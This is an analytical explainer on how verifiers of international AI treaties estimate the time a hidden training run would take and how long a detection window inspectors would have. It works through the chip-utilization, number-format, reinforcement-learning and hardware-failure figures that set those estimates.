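# Optimistic and pessimistic utilization assumptions in sizing detection windows for AI treaties

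## What a detection window is and how training time is calculated

A detection window in AI treaty verification is the time a verifier has to discover a forbidden training run and stop it before it finishes. Its length depends on how fast the violator can train. Outsiders cannot observe that speed, so whoever designs the inspections has to assume one. They can use either the highest speed the hardware could reach or the speeds AI companies have achieved in their own large training runs. For the same hidden machines, these assumptions can give windows of about one week and about four weeks respectively, which place very different demands on inspectors.

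Developers produce an AI model by training it. Software works through a large body of data and slightly adjusts the model's parameters at each step. These parameters are numbers, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training consists of simple arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Each is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP.

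That number appeals to treaty drafters because they can define it and inspectors can estimate it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what AI models can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To close some loopholes, it counts later fine-tuning as part of a training run and requires developers who use a coarser number format than the standard 16-bit one to still count every operation.

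*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement than a cap on training. The United States and China could both keep training large models, but each would have to declare every run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Under either agreement, the violation is the same physical event, a large undeclared training run.

The *verifier* is the state or international body that checks whether the parties keep the agreement. The *cheater* is a party that carries out, or plans, a run the agreement forbids. A cheater could misuse a data center the verifier knows about or train at a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, and they call for different tools. For known sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that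 operators register what their chips have been doing and that the verifier check the entries. A site passes if too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden run. A hidden site has no registered entries to check, so the verifier has to find it before the run finishes.

To gauge how many chips a state might have hidden, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from a public estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. They also argue that the hidden stock can't grow once a treaty is in force if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. In the simplest version of the problem, then, a cheater has a fixed number of hidden chips, and the verifier wants to know how long a training run on them would take.

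### Run time

Run time is the calendar time from the start of a training run to its end. It is the amount of work divided by the speed of the work:

run time = FLOP requirement / (chips × peak throughput × utilization × availability)

- The FLOP requirement is the total FLOP the cheater needs to complete the violation. It need not equal the treaty's cap. A cheater who wants a model far beyond the cap has more work to do.
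- Chips means every chip that takes part in the run, under one roof or several. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with, say, 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together.
- Peak throughput is the most FLOP per second that one chip can perform according to its specification. It holds for a stated number format, since chips handle coarse numbers faster than precise ones.
- Utilization is the share of peak throughput that goes into training the model while the run is active. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the share is always below 100%. Engineers usually report it as model FLOP utilization, or MFU.
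- Availability is the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. Hardware fails, the run goes back to its last saved state, and the cluster repeats some of the work.

The four factors in the denominator multiply, so halving utilization doubles the run time, just as halving the number of chips would. An error in the estimate of a cheater's utilization therefore changes the estimated run time as much as a proportionally equal error in the chip count. Even if intelligence agencies counted hidden chips to within 20%, planners could lose that precision by misjudging utilization by a factor of two.

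Scher and colleagues run this calculation for a very small cluster. Their draft lets anyone keep up to 16 unmonitored H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip. They find that 16 H100s running at 50% utilization in an 8-bit number format would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The formula reproduces both results if availability is 100% and each chip peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That peak is twice the 0.989 × 10^15 that the draft gives for 16-bit numbers, so using the 16-bit format at the same utilization would double both times.

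A larger cheater might have 10,000 hidden H100s and need 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in that draft. The chip count is illustrative, but it is near the largest cluster that a state could hope to hide in one place. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues likewise think that intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about this size. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the cluster's chips would cost a little over $300 million, a small sum for a government that badly wants a forbidden model.

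In 16-bit format, 10,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that rate gives a run time of 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days, assuming full utilization and no failures. Shavit (2023) gets nearly the same number in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. With the H100 rounded up to 10^15 FLOP per second, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP needs 115,000 H100-days, which is 11.5 days for 10,000 chips.

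If the cheater instead gets 40% utilization, an ordinary level for a large run, and 90% availability, the cluster averages 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of its peak speed. The same run then takes 32.5 days, as long as it would take on 3,600 chips running constantly at peak speed.

### From run time to the detection window

Discovery does not stop a run. Analysts have to convince themselves that the evidence is sound, governments have to agree on what to do, and somebody has to get the machines switched off. The time from discovery to that moment is the *response time*, and the verifier has to fit it in before the run ends:

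detection window = run time − response time

The detection window is the time after a training run starts during which discovering it still helps. If the window is 20 days, discovery on day 21 is too late.

The response time could be hours or months, depending mostly on politics. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, which is quick if the run is on the party's own soil and the party is willing. Halting a run that a rival government is sheltering could take longer. Challenge inspections (visits to a site under suspicion) are approved by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and one of those two may well be the suspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but this does not cover hidden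 clusters.

Suppose the response takes 5 days. This figure is also only illustrative, and a brisk one.

| | Full utilization, no failures | 40% utilization, 90% availability |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 11.7 days | 32.5 days |
| Response time | 5 days | 5 days |
| Detection window | 6.7 days | 27.5 days |

The run times differ by a factor of 2.8, but the windows differ by a factor of 4.1, because the same 5-day response time is subtracted from both run times and 5 days is a larger share of 11.7 than of 32.5. Subtracting a response time therefore magnifies any uncertainty about the cheater's speed. If the response took 12 days, the fast cheater would finish before anyone could intervene, even if the verifier learned of the run in its first hour. The verifier would still have nearly three weeks to detect the slow cheater's run.

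Suppose inspectors can check every suspicious building in a country once every two weeks and always recognize a hidden cluster when they see one (a generous assumption). They would catch the slow cheater with time to spare, but the fast cheater could start the day after a visit and finish before the next one.

The detection window starts only when the training run does, so it somewhat understates the verifier's chances of catching a violation. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a violation even if nobody is training on it. The verifier may therefore have months before the run to notice the building, the power supply or the missing chips, and the detection window applies only if the verifier misses all of these.

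*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines a similar quantity, the "response window", for a different problem. It is the time a lagging country would need to catch up secretly with a rival that has paused its AI development, minus the delay in carrying out a response. In Gan's illustrative model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over the first two years of a pause because both countries keep accumulating computing power. By contrast, the detection window for a single training run on a fixed stock of chips shrinks only if the chips are used more efficiently or the violation comes to need less computation.

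### Stopping a run and finding it afterwards

The definition above sets a demanding standard because the verifier must stop the run before it ends. Much verification work aims at something easier. In Shavit's scheme, chips save traces of the model in their memory at random moments, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden run. The scheme aims to catch the run within a set number of days after it has finished (30 in the worked examples). Shavit adds that a verifier who wants to catch the run earlier can set the alarm at a fraction of the forbidden amount and sample chips on a rolling basis.

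The cheater's utilization, and so its speed, matters much less if the verifier only needs to find a run afterwards than if it must interrupt the run. With 30 days of grace after the run ends, the verifier of the 10,000-chip cluster has 41.7 days from the start if the cheater is fast and 62.5 days if the cheater is slow. These differ by a factor of 1.5, compared with 4.1 for the detection window.

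Whether it is enough to find a prohibited training run afterwards depends on what the cheater fears. Shavit assumes a party that will break the rules only if it can keep looking compliant, and near-certain exposure a month later is a real deterrent to such a party. It would not deter a government that expects the finished model to be worth the scandal. Exposure also cannot undo the training, and Shavit acknowledges that a model's owner can copy it without anyone noticing and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. Daley writes that a regime that finds a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a stricter standard, defining "early" detection as detection before a country has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage.

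Read strictly, that last requirement demands more than stopping the run before it ends, because an unfinished model may have value too. In the example, the latest useful discovery comes when the fast cheater has done 57% of the computation and the slow one 85%, and both are about to finish when the response arrives. Shavit notes that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as computation grows, and is therefore not very worried about runs that exceed the limit by less than a factor of two. But this also means that a run halted at 95% has probably already yielded most of what the full run would. A verifier can account for this by keeping the formula and lowering the FLOP requirement to the point at which a partly trained model becomes dangerous, which shortens the window.

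### Optimistic for whom?

The terms for utilization assumptions are easy to confuse. Assuming that a cheater will use every chip at 100% is *optimistic* about utilization, but it is the cautious assumption for the verifier because it gives the shortest detection window and therefore the strictest inspection schedule. For an engineer planning a company's own training run to a deadline, the cautious assumption is low utilization.

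Words like "conservative" and "optimistic" are ambiguous unless the writer says whose point of view they reflect, and published work uses more than one. Shavit "conservatively" assumes that training makes perfect use of every chip, which is conservative for the verifier. Scher and colleagues call their assumption of 50% utilization "realistic but optimistic", which is how it looks to whoever is doing the training. Both assumptions lean towards a fast cheater, but a reader who saw the two adjectives without the numbers would guess that they leaned in opposite directions. "Pessimistic" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a verifier who fears the worst about the cheater's speed or a low estimate of that speed.

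Two plainer terms avoid this problem. A *best-case figure*, meaning best for the cheater, is the highest throughput the cheater could reach, and it gives the shortest window. A *realized figure* is the throughput that actual large training runs have achieved, and it gives a longer window. In the example, full utilization without failures represents the best-case figure, and 40% utilization with 90% availability represents the realized figure.

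That stand-in is slightly too optimistic, since no cluster trains at its full rated speed. The true best-case figure lies between the two columns of the table, but it is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilization anyone could achieve, given a description of a cluster and the job it is running, as an open research problem in verification.

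## Peak, best achieved and typical chip utilization

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, and described its training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The main stage ran on 6,144 GB300s, which are newer and faster Nvidia chips than the H100. It used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. At their full rated speed, the chips would have finished in 2.8 days, but they took 21.9. Most of the difference came from low utilization, since the chips averaged 18% of their peak while training. Failures and other uses of the cluster explain a small part.

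A verifier worried about a secret run of this size would want to know how much of the missing 82% of peak throughput a better team could recover. That depends first on what the percentage measures, and then on what causes the loss.

### How engineers measure utilization

Engineers don't count a run's operations one by one. They measure how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the cluster processes per second and multiply by the FLOP that the model needs for each token:

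MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (chips × peak throughput)

Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, adds computation that grows with the length of the text.

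*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) gives all the numbers needed to calculate chip utilization in a small case. The model has 8 billion parameters and needs 57.9 billion FLOP per token, including attention. Each Nvidia GB200 chip processed 18,812 tokens per second in 16-bit format. That comes to 1,090 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), or 43.6% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

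Many of the largest recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Only the parameters used for a token count towards its FLOP. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives the figure above of 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is similar to MFU but also counts recomputed work. Chips have limited memory, so developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute everything, training takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives an example with an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GB200s. The training software reported an MFU of 26%. Counting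 the recomputed work raised this to 33%, close to the hardware measurement of 34%.

MFU is the right measure for estimating run time because, like the usual estimate of a run's FLOP requirement, it leaves out repeated work. Using 33% instead of 26% in the run-time formula would make that run look a fifth shorter than it was. A verifier who measures from outside could easily make this mistake, since the instruments register repeated work too. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that power draw is also a poor guide to training speed when a chip is waiting for data from memory, because the chip can look busy while its MFU drops.

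### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip's rated peak is the speed of its matrix units, the circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, and assumes that they always have work and data. Even a program that only multiplies matrices falls short of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, cites a maximum achievable rate of 794.5 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an H100. The rated peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so training can reach at most about 80% of it.

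Memory traffic lowers utilization further. A GB200 can do about 310 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. Matrix multiplication can still keep the chip busy, because it uses each fetched number many times. Other steps, such as adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers, can't. Each addition requires reading or writing six bytes, and the matrix units could have done almost 1,900 operations in that time. This imbalance has grown. By the specifications in *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a paper on ByteDance's training system, the older A100 could do 156 operations per byte and the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, about 290. The ByteDance team found that MFU on mixture-of-experts models fell as chips got faster, because memory speed had not kept pace.

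Some work doesn't suit the matrix units, such as rescaling numbers, applying simple functions to them and, in mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens by destination. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time in Llama 3 405B, a *dense* model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), but less than half in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters. The many small sub-networks in mixture-of-experts models also produce matrices too small to fill the matrix units, and some sub-networks receive too many tokens while others sit idle.

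Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them over many chips, which have to exchange results. Without special measures, this communication can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. How much it slows training depends largely on how the chips are connected. GB200s come in racks of 72 with very fast links, so NVIDIA's engineers could keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. H100s have fast links only among groups of eight, so the engineers had to schedule other computation during the transfers to keep the chips busy.

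Developers may also arrange chips in a pipeline, in which each group of chips, or stage, holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The last stage is idle at the start of each training step until the first batch of data reaches it, and the early stages are idle at the end. With 4 stages and 12 batches, each chip works for 12 of 15 time slots and is idle 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical loss with 4 stages at 15% to 25%. More batches would reduce this loss, but the amount of data a training step can use is limited. When ByteDance's engineers spread a fixed amount of data per step over 1,440 H800s instead of 240, MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%.

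The remedies interfere with each other. Recomputing results saves memory but requires more arithmetic. In NVIDIA's tests on GB200s, 8-bit arithmetic became so fast that the CPUs that issue instructions to the chips could no longer keep up. Skilled engineers can recover much of the lost throughput, but this takes months of tuning for one model on one kind of cluster.

### What large runs have achieved

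Google popularized model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that reached 46% on 6,144 of Google's own chips. In 2024 ByteDance reported 55% for a 175-billion-parameter model trained with its MegaScale system on 12,288 chips, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. All three models were dense, and all three companies measured utilization against a 16-bit peak.

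Reported utilization has mostly been lower since then. ByteDance's engineers got 28% on 1,440 chips, half of what the company had reported for a dense model a year earlier. Beam averaged 18%, or 21% once the run had settled after a restart. The run in *EngGPT2* (2026), a much smaller project on up to 512 chips, averaged about 21% and peaked at 31%. Utilization is lower because these teams train mixture-of-experts models on faster chips, and both changes lower MFU.

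Developers accept lower utilization with mixture-of-experts models because these models need much less computation for the same quality, in some recent cases ten times less, according to NVIDIA's engineers. A cheater could train a dense model and reach 40% or 50% utilization, but would need far more computation. A verifier should therefore take utilization and the FLOP requirement from the same kind of model. Combining the 20% utilization of a mixture-of-experts run with the FLOP requirement of a dense one would greatly overestimate the run time.

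Longer texts can lower MFU further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection leaves attention out of its count, and attention takes up more of the work as texts get longer. NVIDIA's engineers sustained 1,150 TFLOP/s per GB300 on texts of 131,000 tokens with another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B.

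The higher recent figures come from small clusters and tuned benchmarks. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of 558 TFLOP/s per chip, or 56% of peak, on 128 H100s. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists 2,030 TFLOP/s per chip for the dense Llama 3 70B on 64 GB300s. Benchmarks somewhat overstate the utilization that chips reach on real workloads. In its DeepSeek-V3 tests, NVIDIA forced the router to send every sub-network the same number of tokens, which doesn't happen with real data. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026), which describes a system for training on images and text together, reports a 17% gap in MFU between real and synthetic workloads.

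| Model | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of own format's peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 405 | 18% | 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| ByteDance 352B | 1,440 H800 | 16-bit | 276 | 28% | 28% | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | 34% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
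| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% | 21% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% | 19% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Dense model from *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 16-bit | 558 | 56% | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 GB300 | 8-bit | 2,030 | 81% | 41% | NVIDIA |
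| Llama-type 8B | 32 GB200 | 4-bit | 2,190 | 88% | 22% | Hu |

Even the 16-bit peak isn't quite fixed. Reflection uses 2,250 TFLOP/s for its GB300s, which is a figure for a lower-power version. Against the more usual 2,500 TFLOP/s, its average utilization would be 16%.

### The same run against two peaks

The two percentage columns differ because a chip's peak depends on how coarse the numbers are. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 work out at 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers, 5,000 for 8-bit and 10,000 for 4-bit. (The headline 16-bit and 8-bit figures on that page are twice as high, because they assume a special mode for matrices in which half the numbers are zero.)

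A chip's reported utilization depends on which peak it is measured against. When DeepSeek-V3 ran on 256 GB200s in 8-bit format, each chip delivered 1,048 TFLOP/s, which is 21% of the 8-bit peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s and 42% of the 16-bit peak. Both ways of calculating utilization are in use. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the 16-bit peak.

The miscount comes from applying one number format's utilization percentage to another format's peak. The same chips delivered 857 TFLOP/s in 16-bit format, or 34% of peak, and 1,048 TFLOP/s in 8-bit format. Switching to 8-bit doubled the peak but raised the measured speed by only 22%, because memory traffic, communication and idle stages don't shrink along with the arithmetic. A verifier who expects a cheater to use 8-bit numbers might multiply the 8-bit peak by 34% and get about 1,710 TFLOP/s.

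The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier example has about the same 16-bit peak as 4,000 GB200s. At the measured 8-bit speed, those GB200s would need 27.6 days for 10^25 FLOP, not counting failures. The mismatched figures give 16.9 days. That underestimate would make the verifier too cautious. If the verifier instead combined the 8-bit utilization of 21% with the 16-bit peak, it would estimate 55 days, and inspectors could plan for a window twice as long as the real one.

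Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization in 8-bit format. On a GB200, that would be 2,500 TFLOP/s, faster than any run in the table. They also use the same assumption to estimate what large runs cost.

The gap between peak and achieved speed is even wider with 4-bit numbers. The GB200's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak. The GB300's is six times, because it keeps the GB200's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds but reaches 15,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Measured gains are much smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model about 20% faster in 4-bit than in 16-bit. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 for models of 3 to 11 billion parameters. Hu got a speedup of 1.5 with NVIDIA's standard software and 2.0 with custom code. The custom code reached 88% of the 16-bit peak, and a faster version could exceed 100%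 because the chip was doing 4-bit arithmetic.

Coarse numbers can also make the model slightly worse. A variant of Hu's fastest method, running at nearly the same speed, ended with a training error about 2% above that of 16-bit training. The increase in error can be smaller in large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in 4-bit format and kept the error within 0.4% on average. It did so partly by leaving the most sensitive parts of the model in finer formats, which is one reason such runs don't get the full fourfold speedup. That run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a verifier can't assume that a cheater would stay with 16-bit numbers.

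### Reinforcement learning

All of these figures come from training on existing text. Developers now also use much of their computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. This means the cluster generates text as well as training on it, and generation and training use chips very differently.

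A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters involved from memory. In 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, which is one operation per byte. A GB200 can do 310 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would run at about 0.3% of its peak when generating a single answer. Developers get much higher utilization by generating many answers at once, so that each read of the parameters is used for all of them. Even so, *AReaL-Hex* (2025), which describes a system for this kind of training, treats memory speed as the limit on generation and arithmetic as the limit on learning.

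Chips also lose time waiting for each other. If a system alternates between generating answers and training on them, the slowest answer delays the whole batch, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that most chips sit idle until it is finished. Systems such as Miles avoid this alternation by using separate pools of chips to generate and train at the same time. Some chips can still sit idle because answers vary so much in length, which *History Rhymes* (2025) calls a persistent bottleneck in existing systems.

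Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning. Over four weeks, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, or about 340 per chip per day. For every chip that trained the model, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated text, so 16% to 20% of the chips did the work that MFU measures. If those training chips ran at 8% to 14% MFU, as in Beam's long-text stages, their work used 1% to 3% of the cluster's peak. This is a rough guess because Reflection gives no MFU for its reinforcement learning.

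Developers therefore tend to measure progress in reinforcement learning in other units, such as attempts or tokens per hour. A verifier can still use the run-time formula by stating whether the FLOP requirement includes the computation for generating text and using a utilization figure that covers the same work. A utilization figure from ordinary training would make a reinforcement learning run look several times faster than it is.

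The split into pools may make cheating easier in one respect, because the chips that generate text don't have to match the ones that train. The *AReaL-Hex* system, for example, is designed to spread the work over different kinds of chips. A cheater with a mix of old and new chips could use more of them this way than in ordinary training.

### Ceiling, best demonstrated and typical

For ordinary training, the evidence supports three values in each format. The speeds in brackets apply them to a GB200.

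| | 16-bit, share of 16-bit peak | 8-bit, share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | 80% (2,000 TFLOP/s) | 80% (4,000 TFLOP/s) |
| Best publicly demonstrated | 56% (1,400 TFLOP/s) | 41% (2,030 TFLOP/s) |
| Typical large run | 25% (625 TFLOP/s) | 20% (1,000 TFLOP/s) |

The ceiling is the share of peak that pure matrix multiplication reaches on an H100, and the table assumes that it also holds for newer chips and 8-bit numbers. However, the ceiling varies with the hardware. *Quartet II* reports reaching 92% of the 16-bit peak with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090. That graphics card has less than a tenth of the GB200's 16-bit speed, so its memory can more easily supply data fast enough, and a single card loses no time waiting for others.

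The best 16-bit figure comes from a cluster of only 128 chips, but ByteDance reached 55% on 12,288 chips in 2024, which shows that a dense model can get nearly as much at full scale. The best 8-bit figure, 41%, has no similar large-scale result to support it. When NVIDIA went from 512 to 5,120 chips in a 2025 benchmark, throughput per chip fell by 15%, and a similar loss would lower the 8-bit figure to about 35%.

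The typical 16-bit figure is in the middle of the utilization range for recent mixture-of-experts runs. The 40% in the earlier example suits a dense model like Llama 3. The typical 8-bit figure is less well supported and probably too high, because it comes from NVIDIA's tuned benchmarks.

The ceiling is about three times the typical figure in 16-bit format and four times in 8-bit format. For 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s in 16-bit format, the ceiling, best achieved and typical values give run times of 15, 21 and 47 days, not counting time lost to failures. A verifier who doesn't know which format the cheater will use has to allow for anything from 625 to 4,000 TFLOP/s per GB200, more than a sixfold range. Most of that range is above any throughput that a developer has publicly demonstrated.

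The best demonstrated figure also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026 NVIDIA reported that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300, up from 1,298 three months earlier on the same hardware.

### Would a secret project do worse?

No public source measures the utilization of a secret training run, so the evidence is indirect. Utilization might be lower in secret because the team would have fewer people to learn from. ByteDance's in-house system trained 1.65 to 1.88 times faster than a standard open-source package on the same chips, which suggests what a team might lose without comparable experts. But this advantage doesn't stay private for long. ByteDance published its methods, and NVIDIA put its 2026 improvements into software that its customers can download. A government could also recruit engineers who have done this work at an AI company.

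Open projects don't achieve high utilization either. Reflection reported 18% for its first model, which it trained with ample funding on some of the best chips available. *EngGPT2* reports slightly higher utilization with less than a tenth as many chips. A secret cluster would probably also be small, to avoid detection, and small clusters lose less time to communication between chips.

Scattered hardware is the more serious handicap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a job to random machines, even within one 512-chip cluster, can make it two to three times slower because the network gets congested. A cheater forced to spread chips over several buildings, or to use smuggled chips and ordinary network equipment, could easily lose that much. A cheater with a complete modern cluster in a single hidden building would have no obvious reason to fall below the typical figure.

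## Hardware failures and lost training time

Utilization describes a running cluster, but large clusters often stop. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

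One failed chip can halt thousands because the chips train in lockstep. At each step, they process different pieces of data, then combine their results into a single update to the model's parameters. None can start the next step until this update is done. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual communication software can't drop a dead chip from the group, so the operator has to replace the faulty machine and restart the whole job.

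The job then resumes from its latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the parameters and whatever else the cluster needs to continue.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more chips that can fail. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for almost six years between failures, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would fail every 5 hours and one of 100,000 every half hour.

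The failure rate varies a good deal. On a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar's team counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one per 83,000 chip-hours if each server holds eight chips. At 100,000 chips, they found a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 chip-hours. New clusters tend to fail more often. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), a report on models trained with several cloud providers, found that a cluster's reliability depended heavily on whether earlier customers had used it for large training jobs.

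### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let *s* be the time that training stands still for each save, *M* the mean time between failures and *t* the interval between checkpoints. The share of time lost is then approximately

s/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work: a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so it costs t/2, and this happens once every M. Setting the derivative to zero gives −s/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is

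t = √(2sM)

The two terms are equal at that interval, and the total loss is √(2s/M). It is called the Young–Daly interval, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who later refined it to allow for restart time.

With 10,000 chips, the mean time between failures, M, is 300 minutes. If each save takes 1 minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 300), or about 25 minutes, and the cluster loses 8% of its time. If each save takes 10 seconds, the best interval falls to 10 minutes and the loss to 3%.

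Restarting takes time as well. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, include it by calculating availability as

availability = (M − M × s/t) / (M + t/2 + R)

where *R* is the time needed to recover from a failure. The table applies this to the 10,000-chip cluster with two recovery times. They come from *SIGMA* (2025), in which Microsoft researchers describe running about 2,000 accelerators of a new and immature type. Recovery took 2.5 hours on average when operators did it by hand and under 10 minutes once software did it for them.

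| Time per save | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Availability, 10-minute recovery | Availability, 2.5-hour recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25 minutes | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 3% | 94% | 65% |
| 0.02 seconds | 27 seconds | 0.1% | 97% | 67% |

The last row is realistic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting the pause for each save on 16,384 chips from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds by copying the data in the background while training continued. For a competent team, saving takes almost no training time, and most of the remaining loss comes from finding the fault and restarting.

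Faults can take hours to find when they produce no error message. At ByteDance, failures that did produce one took about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A job that silently hung took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Engineers needed over eight hours of tests to find a chip that was computing wrong numbers without reporting an error.

### What large operators achieve

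Recent runs have mostly kept availability above 90%.

| Run | Chips | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| LongCat-Flash | tens of thousands | 98.5% | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* |
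| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% | *Gemini 2.5* |

The definitions differ slightly. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, gives its figure as "availability" without explaining how it treats repeated work. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but that about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. Excluding those steps leaves about 89%, which is closer to what the run-time formula requires.

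Much of the improvement came from experience. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier OPT-175B run lost 56% of its time to failures. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google raised the share of time its largest job spent on useful training from 85% to 97% with the first Gemini model. It did this by keeping spare copies of the model in memory, which let it recover without reading from storage.

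Availability falls again at very large scale. Salpekar's team measured a 10-minute recovery on 98,000 chips. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster trains for 8 minutes out of every 18, an availability of 44%. To reduce this loss, they divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so the others can keep training while one recovers. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises availability to 80%. Neither availability figure applies to a cluster small enough to hide in one building, which would fail far less often.

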